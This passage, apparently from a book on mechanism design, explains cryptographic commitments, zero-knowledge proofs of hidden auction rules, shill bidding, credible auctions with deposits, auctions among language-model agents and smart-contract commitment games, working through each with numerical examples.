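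Canetti and colleagues keep the three messages but change what the seller sends. His first message contains a cryptographic commitment to the mechanism and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed mechanism has the two properties. The buyer reports her type as before. His last message contains the outcome and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed mechanism gives this outcome for her report. Since she still only makes a report, she has the same strategies as under public rules. Earlier cryptographers mostly hid the bids and kept the rules public, and their methods add moves that participants can use to threaten each other.

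Canetti and colleagues leave the seller's reasons for secrecy out of their model. In a single sale to one buyer, hiding the price earns the seller nothing extra, as Goethe's case showed. Secrecy matters more when the parties will bargain again, or when others are watching. The paper cites Hörner and Vieille (2009), who found that parties bargaining over goods of uncertain quality are more likely to agree if rejected offers stay secret. It also cites an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov (2018) on a system for matching people to places. Participants told only that honesty was their best choice reported truthfully more often than those also told how the system worked.

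### Committing to a price of 5

Suppose the price is a whole number from 0 to 7, which can be written in three binary digits. The seller calculates modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, and uses the ten squares modulo 23 other than 1, which are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Each of these is a power of every other. A public source of randomness picks two of them as bases, say g = 2 and h = 3.

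The seller's price is 5, or 101 in binary. For each digit he picks a secret random exponent between 1 and 10. He raises 3 to that exponent if the digit is 1, and 2 if the digit is 0. With the exponents 4, 3 and 2, he gets

3⁴ = 12, 2³ = 8, 3² = 9 (modulo 23),

and sends the buyer (12, 8, 9). To open the commitment later, he discloses the digits and exponents, and she repeats the calculation.

She learns nothing about the price from the three numbers, however much computing power she has. She can work out that 12 is both 3⁴ and 2¹⁰, but the seller chose the exponent at random, so he was equally likely to arrive at 12 from either base.

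In this small example, however, the seller can do the same calculation and cheat. He can claim that he obtained 12 as 2¹⁰, so that the first digit is 0 and the price is 1. To switch the digit, he has to know which power of 2 gives 3, which is called a discrete logarithm. Here the answer is 8, and anyone can find it by trying the ten possibilities. Real parameters must be much larger. When the modulus has several hundred digits, nobody knows a feasible way to find the answer on an ordinary computer.

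The seller must also have no say in the choice of bases. If he picked g and then computed h as its eighth power, he would know the discrete logarithm from the start, however large the numbers were. Canetti and colleagues list several sources of randomness that neither side controls, including a public beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms, so a seller who owned one could change his price after seeing the bid. The computer would not reveal the price in an old, unopened commitment, because each number in the commitment fits both digits equally well.

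### Proving that the bid was too low

If the buyer bids 6, the seller opens the commitment and sells to her at 5. If she bids 2, he has to convince her that his price is at least 3 without revealing anything else about it.

In binary, 3 is 011. A number with three binary digits is at least 3 if its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. In general, the hidden number is at least the target if, for every place where the target has a 1, the hidden number has a 1 either there or in some earlier place where the target has a 0. The seller can produce a power of 3 only for digits that are 1, so he can prove that the price is at least 3 by proving that he knows how to write at least one of 12 and 8 as a power of 3, and at least one of 12 and 9. He must not disclose which, because a buyer who learned that the first digit was 1 would know that the price was at least 4.

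To prove that he can write 12 as a power of 3, the seller can use a protocol that Schnorr published in 1991. He picks a random number, say 5, and sends 3⁵ = 13. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 6. The seller multiplies the challenge by his secret exponent, 4, and adds his random number, which gives 29. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so he subtracts 22 and sends 7. She checks that 3⁷ equals 13 × 12⁶, and both come to 2.

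Anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same opening message could calculate the exponent from the two answers. So a seller who doesn't know the exponent can prepare for only one challenge, and he has one chance in eleven of receiving it. With the parameters used in practice, the chance is negligible. The buyer learns nothing about the exponent, because she could have written a valid-looking exchange herself by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating an opening message that fits them.

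The seller can use the same trick to hide which exponent he knows. Under a method that Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published in 1994, he runs one copy of the protocol for 12 and another for 8. The buyer sends a single challenge, which the seller may split between the copies into any two parts that add up to it modulo 11. With numbers of realistic size, he couldn't work out how to write 8 as a power of 3, so he fakes that copy. He chooses the challenge 2 and the answer 6 in advance and computes the opening message 6 from them. When the buyer sends 8, a challenge of 6 is left for the genuine copy.

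| Number | Opening message | Challenge | Answer | Buyer's check (modulo 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 3⁷ = 13 × 12⁶ = 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3⁶ = 6 × 8² = 16 |

Both rows pass, and the buyer can't tell which one the seller faked. The seller could not have faked both, because he had to send the opening messages before he knew what the challenges would add up to.

Canetti and colleagues say the computation is light enough to run on a smartwatch. The buyer has to send a random challenge, a move she would not have under public rules. But all the bids are in by then, so she can't use it to threaten anyone. In practice the seller can derive the challenge from a hash of his own messages, so the buyer sends only her bid.

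The method extends to an auction with several bidders, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the seller's secret minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum is smaller, the seller proves only that it is smaller, so the amount stays secret even though the item sells. The seller does not prove that the second-highest bidder is a real person, so an auctioneer could invent one.

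With two items, the buyer may never learn all the prices. Suppose she wants either a laptop, worth 6 to her, or a tablet, worth 5. The laptop's price is 4, so she gains 2 by buying it. The seller opens the laptop's price and proves that the tablet's price is at least 3, so she could not have gained more than 2 from the tablet.

### Proving that honesty is her best choice

A single fixed price is incentive compatible whatever the price, so the seller has not yet had to prove anything about incentives. Canetti and colleagues next consider a seller with two secret prices, *a* for a half chance of getting the laptop and *b* for the other half chance. The buyer reports her value *v*. If *v*/2 is below *a*, she gets nothing. If *v*/2 is at least *a* but below *b*, she pays *a* for the half chance. Otherwise she pays *a* + *b* and gets the laptop for certain.

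Suppose a is 3 and b is 1. A buyer who values the laptop at 5 gets nothing if she is honest, because half her value, 2.5, is below 3. If she claims a value of 6, she gets the laptop for 4 and gains 1. If a is 1 and b is 3 instead, an honest buyer pays 1 for a 50% chance of getting the laptop, an expected gain of 1.5, and claiming 6 would reduce her gain to 1. The paper proves that honesty is always the buyer's best choice exactly when a is no larger than b.

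The seller therefore commits to the digits of both prices and proves that a ≤ b. For every digit position, he proves that a has a 0 there, or that b has a 1 there, or that in some earlier position a has a 0 and b has a 1. If the buyer later pays a + b, the seller has to prove that the total is right without disclosing a or b, so he also commits to the digits carried in the addition and proves that each step is correct. The same approach works for any computation, since he can commit to every intermediate digit and prove the steps one at a time.

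For a complicated mechanism, there may be no simple inequality that shows whether every type of buyer has a reason to be honest and to take part. The seller then needs a formal proof that they do, for example in Lean. He keeps this proof secret because it would reveal the mechanism, and proves in zero knowledge that he has a valid proof for the program he committed to. The buyer learns that the proof exists and learns upper limits on the lengths of the program and the proof.

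Neither property tells her whether the terms are good. A secret price of 7 satisfies both, and so does a secret price of 1.

### Drawing a random outcome fairly

When the laptop sells, the buyer learns the price and may infer the seller's cost from it. To prevent this, the seller can randomize the payment. If the secret price is 5, the buyer pays 8 with probability 5/8 and otherwise pays nothing. She pays 5 on average but sees only a charge of 8 or 0.

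The seller must not control the draw, and the buyer must not learn the probability. Canetti and colleagues have the two of them make the draw together:

1. The seller picks a random number from 0 to 7, say 6, or 110 in binary. He commits to each digit and also to its opposite, and proves that every pair contains one 0 and one 1.
2. The buyer picks her own random number, say 5, or 101 in binary, and sends it openly.
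3. Wherever her number has a 1, they swap the two commitments in the pair. The first commitments of the three pairs now stand for 011, which is 3.
4. The seller proves that this number is below his secret price, so the buyer pays 8. Had it been 5, 6 or 7, he would have proved that it was not below the price, and she would have paid nothing.

Five of the eight possible results are below 5, so the probability is right. The result is uniformly random if either party picks at random, because the seller commits to his number before he sees hers and she chooses hers without knowing his. She learns only how the result compares with the price.

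A buyer who values the laptop at 6 loses 2 whenever she has to pay 8. Individual rationality holds only on average here, which may satisfy a company that makes thousands of small purchases but not someone buying one laptop. The seller also learns the result before she does. If she is due to pay nothing, he can claim his computer crashed and ask to start again, so here too the parties need a penalty for silence, such as giving her the laptop for free.

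### Four requirements and a theorem

Canetti and colleagues judge a protocol by comparing it with a perfectly trustworthy mediator who would check the mechanism, run it and never disclose it. They state four requirements in terms of B, a bound on the number of steps a cheater can compute, and ε, a bound on the probability that cheating succeeds.

- Implementing: if the designer follows the instructions, every check passes and the outcome is the one his mechanism gives.
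- Committing: whatever a designer limited to B steps does, the checks can all pass only if the outcome comes from an incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism that he fixed before seeing the reports. The probability of an exception is at most ε.
- Hiding: take any two mechanisms that both have the proven properties and give the same outcome for the reports made. A program limited to B steps can't tell which of them the designer used, apart from an advantage of at most ε.
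- Computationally unobtrusive: honest participants need roughly as much computation as they would under public rules. The extra work grows more slowly than any power of B or of 1/ε, so making the protocol much harder to break adds comparatively little to their work.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any B and ε, protocols meeting all four requirements exist for every mechanism that has the two properties and a formal proof of them. The general protocol needs no challenge from the buyer. The theorem holds under any one of four assumptions that well-studied problems are infeasible to solve. These problems include the one behind RSA encryption and "learning with errors", which cryptographers also use to build schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The participants also need a string of public random bits, but they don't have to trust anyone to destroy secret numbers, as some proof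 systems require.

The theorem describes how the work required grows but gives no times in seconds. The smartwatch estimate applies to the examples with hidden prices, for which Canetti and his coauthors designed special proofs. A large mechanism with a long formal proof would probably take far more work.

The committing requirement applies only if the checks pass. Suppose the seller commits to a price of 2 and receives a bid of 7. He can refuse to open the commitment and propose a new sale at 6. The buyer knows he has broken his word, but someone else has to penalize him. She would have the same problem if the rules were public.

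### Contracts with secret terms

An employer can use the same method to hide a contract from the person who signs it. Suppose he offers a worker a fixed share of net revenue (the returns minus his costs). He commits to the contract and proves that it has this form and that, if she works hard, her expected wage is enough to compensate her for the effort. When the returns come in, he pays her and proves that the amount follows from the contract.

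If the returns are 100 and she receives 15, she may have been given a quarter of the 60 left after costs of 40, or three tenths of the 50 left after costs of 50. She learns neither her share nor his costs. Canetti and colleagues mention that an employer could use this to hire several people without letting them compare their terms, which benefits the employer. She can verify from the proof that she will be no worse off for signing, but not whether a colleague got twice her share.

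The employer must also be unable to misstate the inputs. The paper assumes that everyone can observe the returns. His costs are part of the contract he committed to at the start, so he can't inflate them after a good year, but the proof doesn't show that they were accurate to begin with.

### An agent with a private policy

The 2023 version of the paper applies the method to games with several moves. A player commits cryptographically to an entire strategy at the start and proves selected properties of it. With each later move, she proves that the move follows the committed strategy. Canetti and colleagues assume that she would suffer severe consequences if others caught her in an inconsistency. They left this extension out of the 2026 revision for brevity, but added that their framework is theoretically sound for AI agents.

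The buyer whose agent accepts any offer up to a limit can publish this rule, commit to the digits of the limit and prove that the limit is at most 70. The seller then knows that the agent will refuse every offer above 70, including those he never makes, which a proof of a single run could not show. After each of the agent's answers, the buyer proves that it was correct for the committed limit.

Keeping the exact limit secret doesn't necessarily help her. The seller can't respond to a number he doesn't know, so a lower secret limit would only lose her deals. She values the laptop at 100 and gains from every purchase below that, so she should set the limit at the full 70. He can work this out and will ask 70. She can influence him only through the part of the policy that she proves, and he has to assume that she chose the rest to suit herself. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable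 deviations rests on the same reasoning.

Secrecy helps the buyer when her best limit depends on something only she knows. Suppose the seller thinks her value is equally likely to be 60 or 100. She would set her limit at 60 if her value were 60 and at 70 if it were 100, but in either case she would prove only that her limit is at most 70. A seller with a cost of 40 then does better to ask 60, for a certain gain of 20, than to ask 70 for an even chance of gaining 30. A buyer with a value of 100 therefore pays 10 less than she would have if the seller had known her limit.

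The seller could prove other properties of a more elaborate policy, such as that its answers don't depend on the time of day, or that an agent that accepts one price would accept any lower one. She needs a formal proof of each property. Canetti and colleagues regard this as a technical constraint, arguing that a designer who knows that a property holds must have some proof of it. That is reasonable for an auction rule or a short program, but much less so for a language model, because its developers know its behaviour mainly from tests, and even a million successful tests don't prove that it will behave well on an untested input.

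The 2023 version also describes a coordinator who privately recommends an action to each player based on a public random draw. He proves beforehand that each player does best to follow the recommendations if the others do, and proves afterwards that he derived the recommendations from the draw. The players never see the rule that turns draws into recommendations.

### Leaks and side deals

Zero knowledge hides everything about the mechanism except what the outcome reveals, and a single outcome can reveal the whole mechanism. The 2023 version gives an example in which a designer chooses among several options for a group and secretly gives some members' interests more weight. To make honest reporting optimal, he pays each member an amount that depends on the weights and on the others' reports. Suppose there are two members, the first has twice the weight of the second, and they value the chosen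 option at 6 and 4. The first receives half of 4, which is 2, and the second receives twice 6, which is 12. Anyone who sees the reports and payments can add each member's value and payment, getting 8 and 16, and conclude that the first member's weight is twice the second's.

The designer could avoid this by hiding the reports too. Canetti and colleagues sketch how to do so with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs. This usually takes much more computation than zero-knowledge proofs. It also gives participants new moves they can use to threaten each other, and a large enough group of them can corrupt the result, which no group of buyers can do in the protocol that hides only the mechanism.

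The seller's proofs cover only the committed program and the reports he received. He can still add an unlisted delivery charge, promise one bidder a private refund, or tell a friend the secret price and show him the exponents to prove it. Cryptography would have made Böttiger unnecessary, but a clerk in Goethe's household could still have written the same letter to Vieweg.

Regulators might still find the proofs useful. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a company could prove that its auctions obey the law without revealing trade secrets. They mention a claim in an antitrust lawsuit that Google adjusted the minimum prices in its auctions. Someone would first have to write the legal requirement as a precise mathematical statement. An official who wants to know whether a company respects the spirit of a rule has to look at the mechanism itself.

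The method also does little to help a buyer choose between two sellers. Each can prove that his secret mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational, but she still doesn't know which one charges less. Canetti and his coauthors think further cryptography could apply her preferences to both hidden offers and reveal only her choice, but they don't work out how.

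## An auctioneer who can invent bidders

Suppose a seller auctions an old laptop to two agents, who bid 10 and 4. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price is 4. Each agent does best to bid its true value, for the same reason as Vieweg in Goethe's sale. But if the seller can read the bids before the auction closes, he can enter a bid of 9 under an invented name. The program then ranks 10, 9 and 4, gives the laptop to the first agent and charges it 9 instead of 4.

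The program has followed its rule. An enclave would report the right measurement, and a zero-knowledge proof that 9 is the correct price for these three bids would pass, because the statement is true. The seller's 9 is a shill bid, a bid that a seller places under an invented bidder's name. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills.

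Encrypting the bids so that only the enclave can read them partly solves this problem. The seller then has to choose his fake bid without seeing the real ones, so it works like a minimum price, which he could have announced anyway. But if his fake bid wins, he may be able to restart the enclave and give it the same encrypted bids without the fake one. To prevent this, something outside the enclave has to record that the auction has already run.

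### Cheating with an innocent explanation

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an auctioneer who speaks to each bidder privately. A bidder knows only what the two of them said, whether he won and what he paid. The auctioneer may depart from the rules as long as everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, meaning that he could have observed the same thing in an honest auction against bidders with other values. The paper calls this a safe deviation. Charging the first agent 9 is safe because an honest rival might have bid 9.

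An auction is credible if no safe deviation from the rules raises the auctioneer's expected revenue. The definition covers both shill bids and lies about real bidders. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. The definition excludes open breaches, such as refusing to sell after the auction ends.

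Akbarpour and Li then prove a trilemma for the sale of a single item. They assume that each bidder knows what the item is worth to him, that the values are independent draws from the same distribution, that this distribution is "regular" (a condition explained below) and that only the winner pays. They consider optimal auctions, which earn the highest expected revenue possible when bidders look after their own interests and are free to stay away. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

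| Auction, with the best minimum price | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these is essentially the only optimal auction with its pair of properties, though the proof for the ascending auction needs further technical conditions.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to misreport. But each bidder has to guess how far below his value he can bid and still win.

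In an ascending auction, bidders drop out as the price rises, and the auctioneer could pretend that someone is still bidding. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, for which the best minimum price is 50. If the last rival drops out at 60, the remaining bidder should pay 60. If the auctioneer instead invents another bid and asks for 70, the bidder accepts with probability 3/4, since his value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Expected revenue falls from 60 to 52.5, and asking for more lowers it further.

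The general proof relies on the fact that honest bidding remains a bidder's best choice under any safe deviation in an ascending auction. If some deviation earned more, the auctioneer could announce it as the rules and still earn more, so the original auction would not have been optimal. The proof only works if the minimum price is right. With a minimum of 30 in the example above, the auctioneer would gain by placing fake bids up to 50.

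An ascending auction can take many rounds, but an online advertising auction has to finish in milliseconds. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, note that a desire for transparency has led major advertising exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions.

### Sealed bids with a deposit

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the trilemma by assuming that the auctioneer can't break a cryptographic commitment. In their deferred-revelation auction:

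1. Each bidder chooses a bid and sends the auctioneer a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. The auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
3. Each bidder opens his commitment by sending the auctioneer his bid and random number.
4. The auctioneer forwards these to all the bidders, who check them against the commitments.
5. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest opened bid or the published minimum, whichever is larger. Anyone who leaves a commitment unopened pays a fine to the winner, which a deposit can guarantee.

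The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but he has to fix their bids before he sees the real ones. If he had to open every fake bid, he could not gain from them. Commitments that are never opened are hard to handle. If the auction stops, anyone can sabotage it by bidding and disappearing. If it restarts, the auctioneer already knows some of the bids. Ignoring the missing bid without imposing a fine lets the auctioneer cheat.

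Ferreira and Weinberg give an example with a minimum price of 1 and one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to reveal hers. If she bid 2, he reveals the fake bid, the tie goes to her and she pays 2. If she bid 1, he conceals the fake bid and she pays 1. He earns 1.5 on average. With a deposit of 1, he loses 1 when he conceals the fake bid, which cancels out her payment. He then earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so he averages 1, the same as an honest auctioneer.

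A similar calculation shows how large the deposit must be for a buyer whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. An honest auctioneer with a minimum price of 50 earns 25 on average. Without deposits, he could place fake bids at 51, 52 and so on up to 99, open only those below her bid and earn about 37. Suppose instead that he must leave a deposit of d and places a single fake bid of b. If her value is above b, she pays b. If it lies between 50 and b, he can conceal the fake bid, collect 50 and forfeit d. His expected revenue is

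b(100 − b)/100 + (50 − d)(b − 50)/100.

With a deposit of 50, the second term is zero and his best choice is b = 50, which earns him 25, the same as being honest. With a deposit of 40, a fake bid of 55 earns him 25.25. Cheating is profitable at any deposit below 50.

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit equal to the best minimum price is enough for a whole class of distributions, however many bidders take part. The class depends on what economists call the virtual value,

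φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f is the corresponding density. The best minimum price is the value at which φ reaches zero. In the example φ(v) is 2v − 100, which is zero at 50. A distribution is regular if φ never falls as v rises, and α-strongly regular if φ rises by at least α for every unit that v rises. The result holds for α = 1, a condition known as a monotone hazard rate. The uniform distribution meets it easily, with a slope of 2, and the exponential distribution meets it exactly. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, prove that no smaller deposit works for this class.

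If everyone knows that no bidder values the item above 100, a deposit of 101 works for any distribution of values, because concealing a fake bid then costs more than any buyer would pay. If values have no such limit, the deposit may fail.

### When a few bidders might pay a fortune

For some goods, a few buyers may be willing to pay far more than the rest. In an extreme case, the probability that a buyer's value exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. Any fixed price above 1 then earns 1 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. The virtual value is zero everywhere, so the distribution is regular but α is 0.

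Suppose each bid requires a deposit of 1 and the auctioneer commits to fake bids of 9, 81 and 729. If the single real bid is below 9, he opens all three and keeps the item. Otherwise he opens the fake bids below the real one and conceals the rest, forfeiting their deposits. On average the buyer pays 2.78 and the auctioneer forfeits 0.21, so he makes 2.57, compared with 1 if he ran the auction honestly. Raising the deposit to 1,000 doesn't prevent this, because he can multiply his fake bids by 1,000 and make the same profit. Ferreira and Weinberg show that with enough fake bids he can earn as much as he likes.

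Distributions with α between 0 and 1 have thinner tails than this but thicker tails than the exponential distribution. For these, Ferreira and Weinberg found deposits that make cheating almost unprofitable. With a single real bidder, they could remove the remaining gain. With two or more, no deposit is large enough to remove it for every distribution in the class, because the auctioneer controls what each bidder hears and when.

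For example, suppose the probability that a value exceeds x is 1/x², so α is 1/2, and the deposit is 100. Agents A and B have sent their commitments. The auctioneer tells A, but not B, that bidding has closed, and A opens its commitment, revealing a bid of 900. He then sends B a commitment to a bid of 1,000 from an invented agent C.

If B bid more than 1,000, the auctioneer opens C's bid and B pays 1,000 instead of 900. If B bid between 900 and 1,000, the auctioneer conceals C's bid, sells to B for 900 and loses the 100 deposit. If B bid less than 900, the auctioneer sells to A, as an honest auctioneer would. Given that B bid more than 900, the probability that B bid more than 1,000 is (900/1,000)², or 81%. The auctioneer therefore gains 100 about four times as often as he loses it. If the deposit were larger, he would wait for a correspondingly larger bid from A.

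For an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the best minimum price and the deposit are both 100. B's bid would then cover the extra 100 only 37% of the time, so cheating would lose money.

### Bidding in public

In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024), bidders post commitments to their bids, and later the bids themselves, on a channel that everyone reads at once, such as a public blockchain. The auctioneer can add messages to the channel but can't delete, delay or change anyone else's. Bidding closes for everyone at the same moment, so the auctioneer has to choose every fake bid before any real bidder reveals a bid.

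With this change, the deferred-revelation auction is credible for every α above 0, provided that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. For α of 1 or more, the deposit is again the best minimum price r. For n bidders and α between 0 and 1, a sufficient deposit is

r × (n/α)^((1 − α)/α) × (1/(1 − α))^(1/α).

When α is 1/2, this comes to 8n times the minimum price, so ten agents bidding for something with a minimum price of 1,000 would each have to lock up 80,000. Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that such large deposits are a limitation. Still, they are far smaller than the deposits that Ferreira and Weinberg proved sufficient for private channels. For the same ten agents, those deposits come to 160,000 times the minimum price, and they only ensure that honesty earns at least 99% of what cheating would.

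A public channel doesn't help when α is 0. The example with fake bids of 9, 81 and 729 had only one real bidder, so the auctioneer could not have been telling different bidders different things. Chitra and colleagues point to a 2022 auction by Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg that combines commitments with rising prices. It is credible for every distribution, but the number of rounds it may take has no upper limit.

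The commitments must be non-malleable as well as hiding and binding. With some schemes that lack this property, anyone who sees a commitment to a bid of b can turn it into a commitment to b − 1 without learning b. An auctioneer could do this to the highest bid, wait for the bidder to open her commitment, then open his own and collect almost her full value.

An auctioneer with several items can also lie about how many he has. If he has three laptops, he can announce four and have a fake bidder win the fourth. Ganesh and Zhang prove that on a public ledger the same deposits still keep the auction credible when there is a fixed number of identical items or separate quotas, such as one for each region. More generally, the deposits suffice when the rule about who can win together forms a structure called a matroid, but under other rules the auction is not always credible.

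### Shill-proof auctions

Running an auction in an enclave that publishes every bid stops the auctioneer from misreporting one bidder's actions to another, but he can still place fake bids. Komo and colleagues study this narrower problem. They distinguish credibility, which concerns the auctioneer's incentive to report one bidder's actions truthfully to others, from shill-proofness, which concerns his incentive to insert bids of his own. An auction is weakly shill-proof if fake bids don't raise the seller's expected profit in equilibrium, and strongly shill-proof if they wouldn't raise his profit even if he knew every bidder's value.

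The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, is strongly shill-proof because a fake bid ends the auction and leaves the seller with the unsold item. Komo and his coauthors prove that, among auctions in which everybody sees every action, the Dutch auction with the right minimum price is the only optimal one that is strongly shill-proof. But bidders have to guess how long they can wait, so they can't simply act on their true values.

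An ascending auction with the best minimum price is only weakly shill-proof. If an agent's published limit is 95, the seller can use fake bids to push the price to 94 without risk. A published limit that helps an agent against a seller who makes a single offer may therefore hurt it in an ascending auction.

Komo and his coauthors also prove a trilemma of their own. No optimal auction can at once take a single sealed bid from each bidder, make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy, and be weakly shill-proof. So even perfect evidence that the program ran correctly doesn't remove the difficulty that Akbarpour and Li found.

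### An auction format for language-model agents

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) proposed a message format for sealed-bid auctions between language-model agents. The messages travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents to delegate tasks to each other and negotiate. The agents send them with a tool they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Both protocols specify how messages travel, but neither has rules to make a negotiation fair or efficient.

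A bidder first sends the auctioneer its bid and a commitment hash, and later sends the bid again with the random number used in the hash. The auctioneer then announces the winner and the payments. A proxy between the agents checks each message and returns any that breaks a rule. The revealed bid must match the hash, no bidder may see another's bid before the auction closes, and the auctioneer must apply the second-price rule.

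The hash protects the auctioneer by stopping bidders from changing their bids late, but it does little for the bidders, because their first message also contains the bid in plain text. An auctioneer who reads bids of 10 and 4 can enter a fake bid of 9 with a valid hash before the auction closes, and the resulting price would still pass the proxy's check. The format has no deposit, no check for invented bidders and no step in which bidders see each other's commitments. To turn it into a deferred-revelation auction, its designers would have to remove the bid from the first message, publish the commitments and add a deposit.

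Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two open-weight models from Meta, both well behind the best models of 2026. Three agents bid in each auction, and the agent with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid its exact value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. An agent that bids 100 for something worth 90 to it would lose money if the auctioneer added a shill bid of 95. Honest bidding is the best choice in this auction, but an agent may still bid something else, so a proof about the auction program doesn't show how the bidders will behave.

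The experiments tested how the agents bid, not whether an auctioneer could cheat them. Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure how much time or how many tokens the proxy's checks used. In a separate bargaining task, the checks made outcomes more consistent but hardly changed their average efficiency.

### Who stands behind a bid

A proof about an auction program shows that the price follows from the bids, but not who placed them. Invented bidders also defeat many older cryptographic protocols, which are secure only if most participants are honest. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that nothing online prevents an auctioneer from creating thousands of fake bidders, who may heavily outnumber the honest people.

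Attesting the bidders doesn't solve this either. A seller can run a genuine copy of a well-known bidding agent in a genuine enclave, give it a value of 9 and let it bid. The agent's measurement is correct and it follows its published policy, even though it is bidding for the seller.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets where personal AI agents buy computing services that share limited capacity, and estimates how much the operator could gain from two ways of cheating. Nudging the payments raised the operator's revenue by at most about 0.02% of the total value the market creates, while inserting a phantom bidder raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. These figures come from computed examples in which each agent has a single task, so a real market could differ considerably.

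Lovén and colleagues also tested checks that bidders could run on a public record of the auction. The checks rejected every kind of altered record they were designed to catch, but when the researchers removed the check against a roster of bidders, the phantom bidder went undetected. If the seller keeps the roster, he can register the phantom himself, so somebody without a stake in the price has to verify that each entry belongs to a separate principal.

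Another remedy is to send the payments to someone other than the operator, which removes the operator's reason to cheat. Lovén and colleagues show that this works only if the operator has no ownership stake at all in the recipient. The remedy also leaves other inputs open to manipulation. A supplier who receives a share of the payments can profit by understating its capacity, since scarcity raises prices. Neither a separate operator nor cryptographic commitments prevent this, and the auction program would correctly allocate the falsely reported capacity.

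## Bidders who commit by smart contract

Public ledgers help protect bidders from a dishonest auctioneer, and they also let bidders bind themselves to policies that everyone can read. Smart contracts suit this purpose because nobody, including the creator, can change one after deployment. A bidder who makes a verifiable commitment can profit at others' expense, but if two bidders commit, both can lose heavily.

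The game of chicken shows how. Suppose the buyer and the seller have each named a price for the laptop, and each can insist on it or yield. If both yield, they split the difference. If both insist, the sale collapses. By now that would cost both of them dearly, because she needs the laptop tomorrow and he has already paid to ship it. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

| | Seller yields | Seller insists |
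|---|---|---|
| **Buyer yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Buyer insists** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Yielding is the better response to a player who insists. The first player to commit visibly to insisting therefore gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. Both have a reason to commit as early as they can, even before they know much about each other. If both commit before either sees the other's commitment, each loses 10, even if flawless attestations show that both agents followed their published policies.

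### Contracts that depend on other contracts

In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model such games as a tree in which each branching point belongs to the player who moves there. A contract cuts some of its owner's later moves but always leaves a way to finish the game. To let a player deploy a contract, they add an earlier move in which she chooses among all possible cuts. Working backwards from the ends of the enlarged tree shows which contract she should deploy.

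Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give an example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* Bob has a coin, which he can keep or hand to Alice. Alice can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin because he knows Alice would never start a war that destroys her too. If Alice can deploy a contract that starts the war unless she gets the coin, Bob hands it over.

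If Bob can deploy a contract too, the order matters. If he deploys first, his contract can bind him to keep the coin whatever she deploys, and her threat would then only destroy her. If she deploys first, her contract can start the war unless his binds him to hand over the coin. Her contract can check that his matches one exact text, as Tennenholtz's program did in the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't have to work out what his would do.

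Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. But their players deploy in turn, so the model leaves out the collision in which both commit without seeing the other's contract. They give a fast method for solving games with two contracts when everyone sees every move, but show that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for it.

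### Two laptops for 3

Bidders in an auction can use smart contracts to deprive the seller of nearly all revenue. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes this attack, which is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the economist who in 1934 studied a dominant firm that commits before its rival. The attack requires at least three bidders and a second item to raffle.

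Suppose a seller auctions two identical laptops to agents A, B and C. They value a laptop at 40, 60 and 100 respectively, and know each other's values. Bids are whole numbers, the two highest bids win, and each winner pays its own bid. Ordinarily B and C both bid 41, just more than A would pay, and the seller receives 82.

Now C deploys the first contract. It bids 2 if the other two have deployed contracts that bid 1, and otherwise it bids 41 as usual. If A and B comply, C gets a laptop for 2, and A and B tie for the other, which the auction awards at random. B then has an even chance of getting a laptop it values at 60 for 1, so its expected gain is 29.5, compared with 19 in the ordinary auction. A's expected gain is 19.5 instead of nothing. So both comply, and the seller receives 3 in total.

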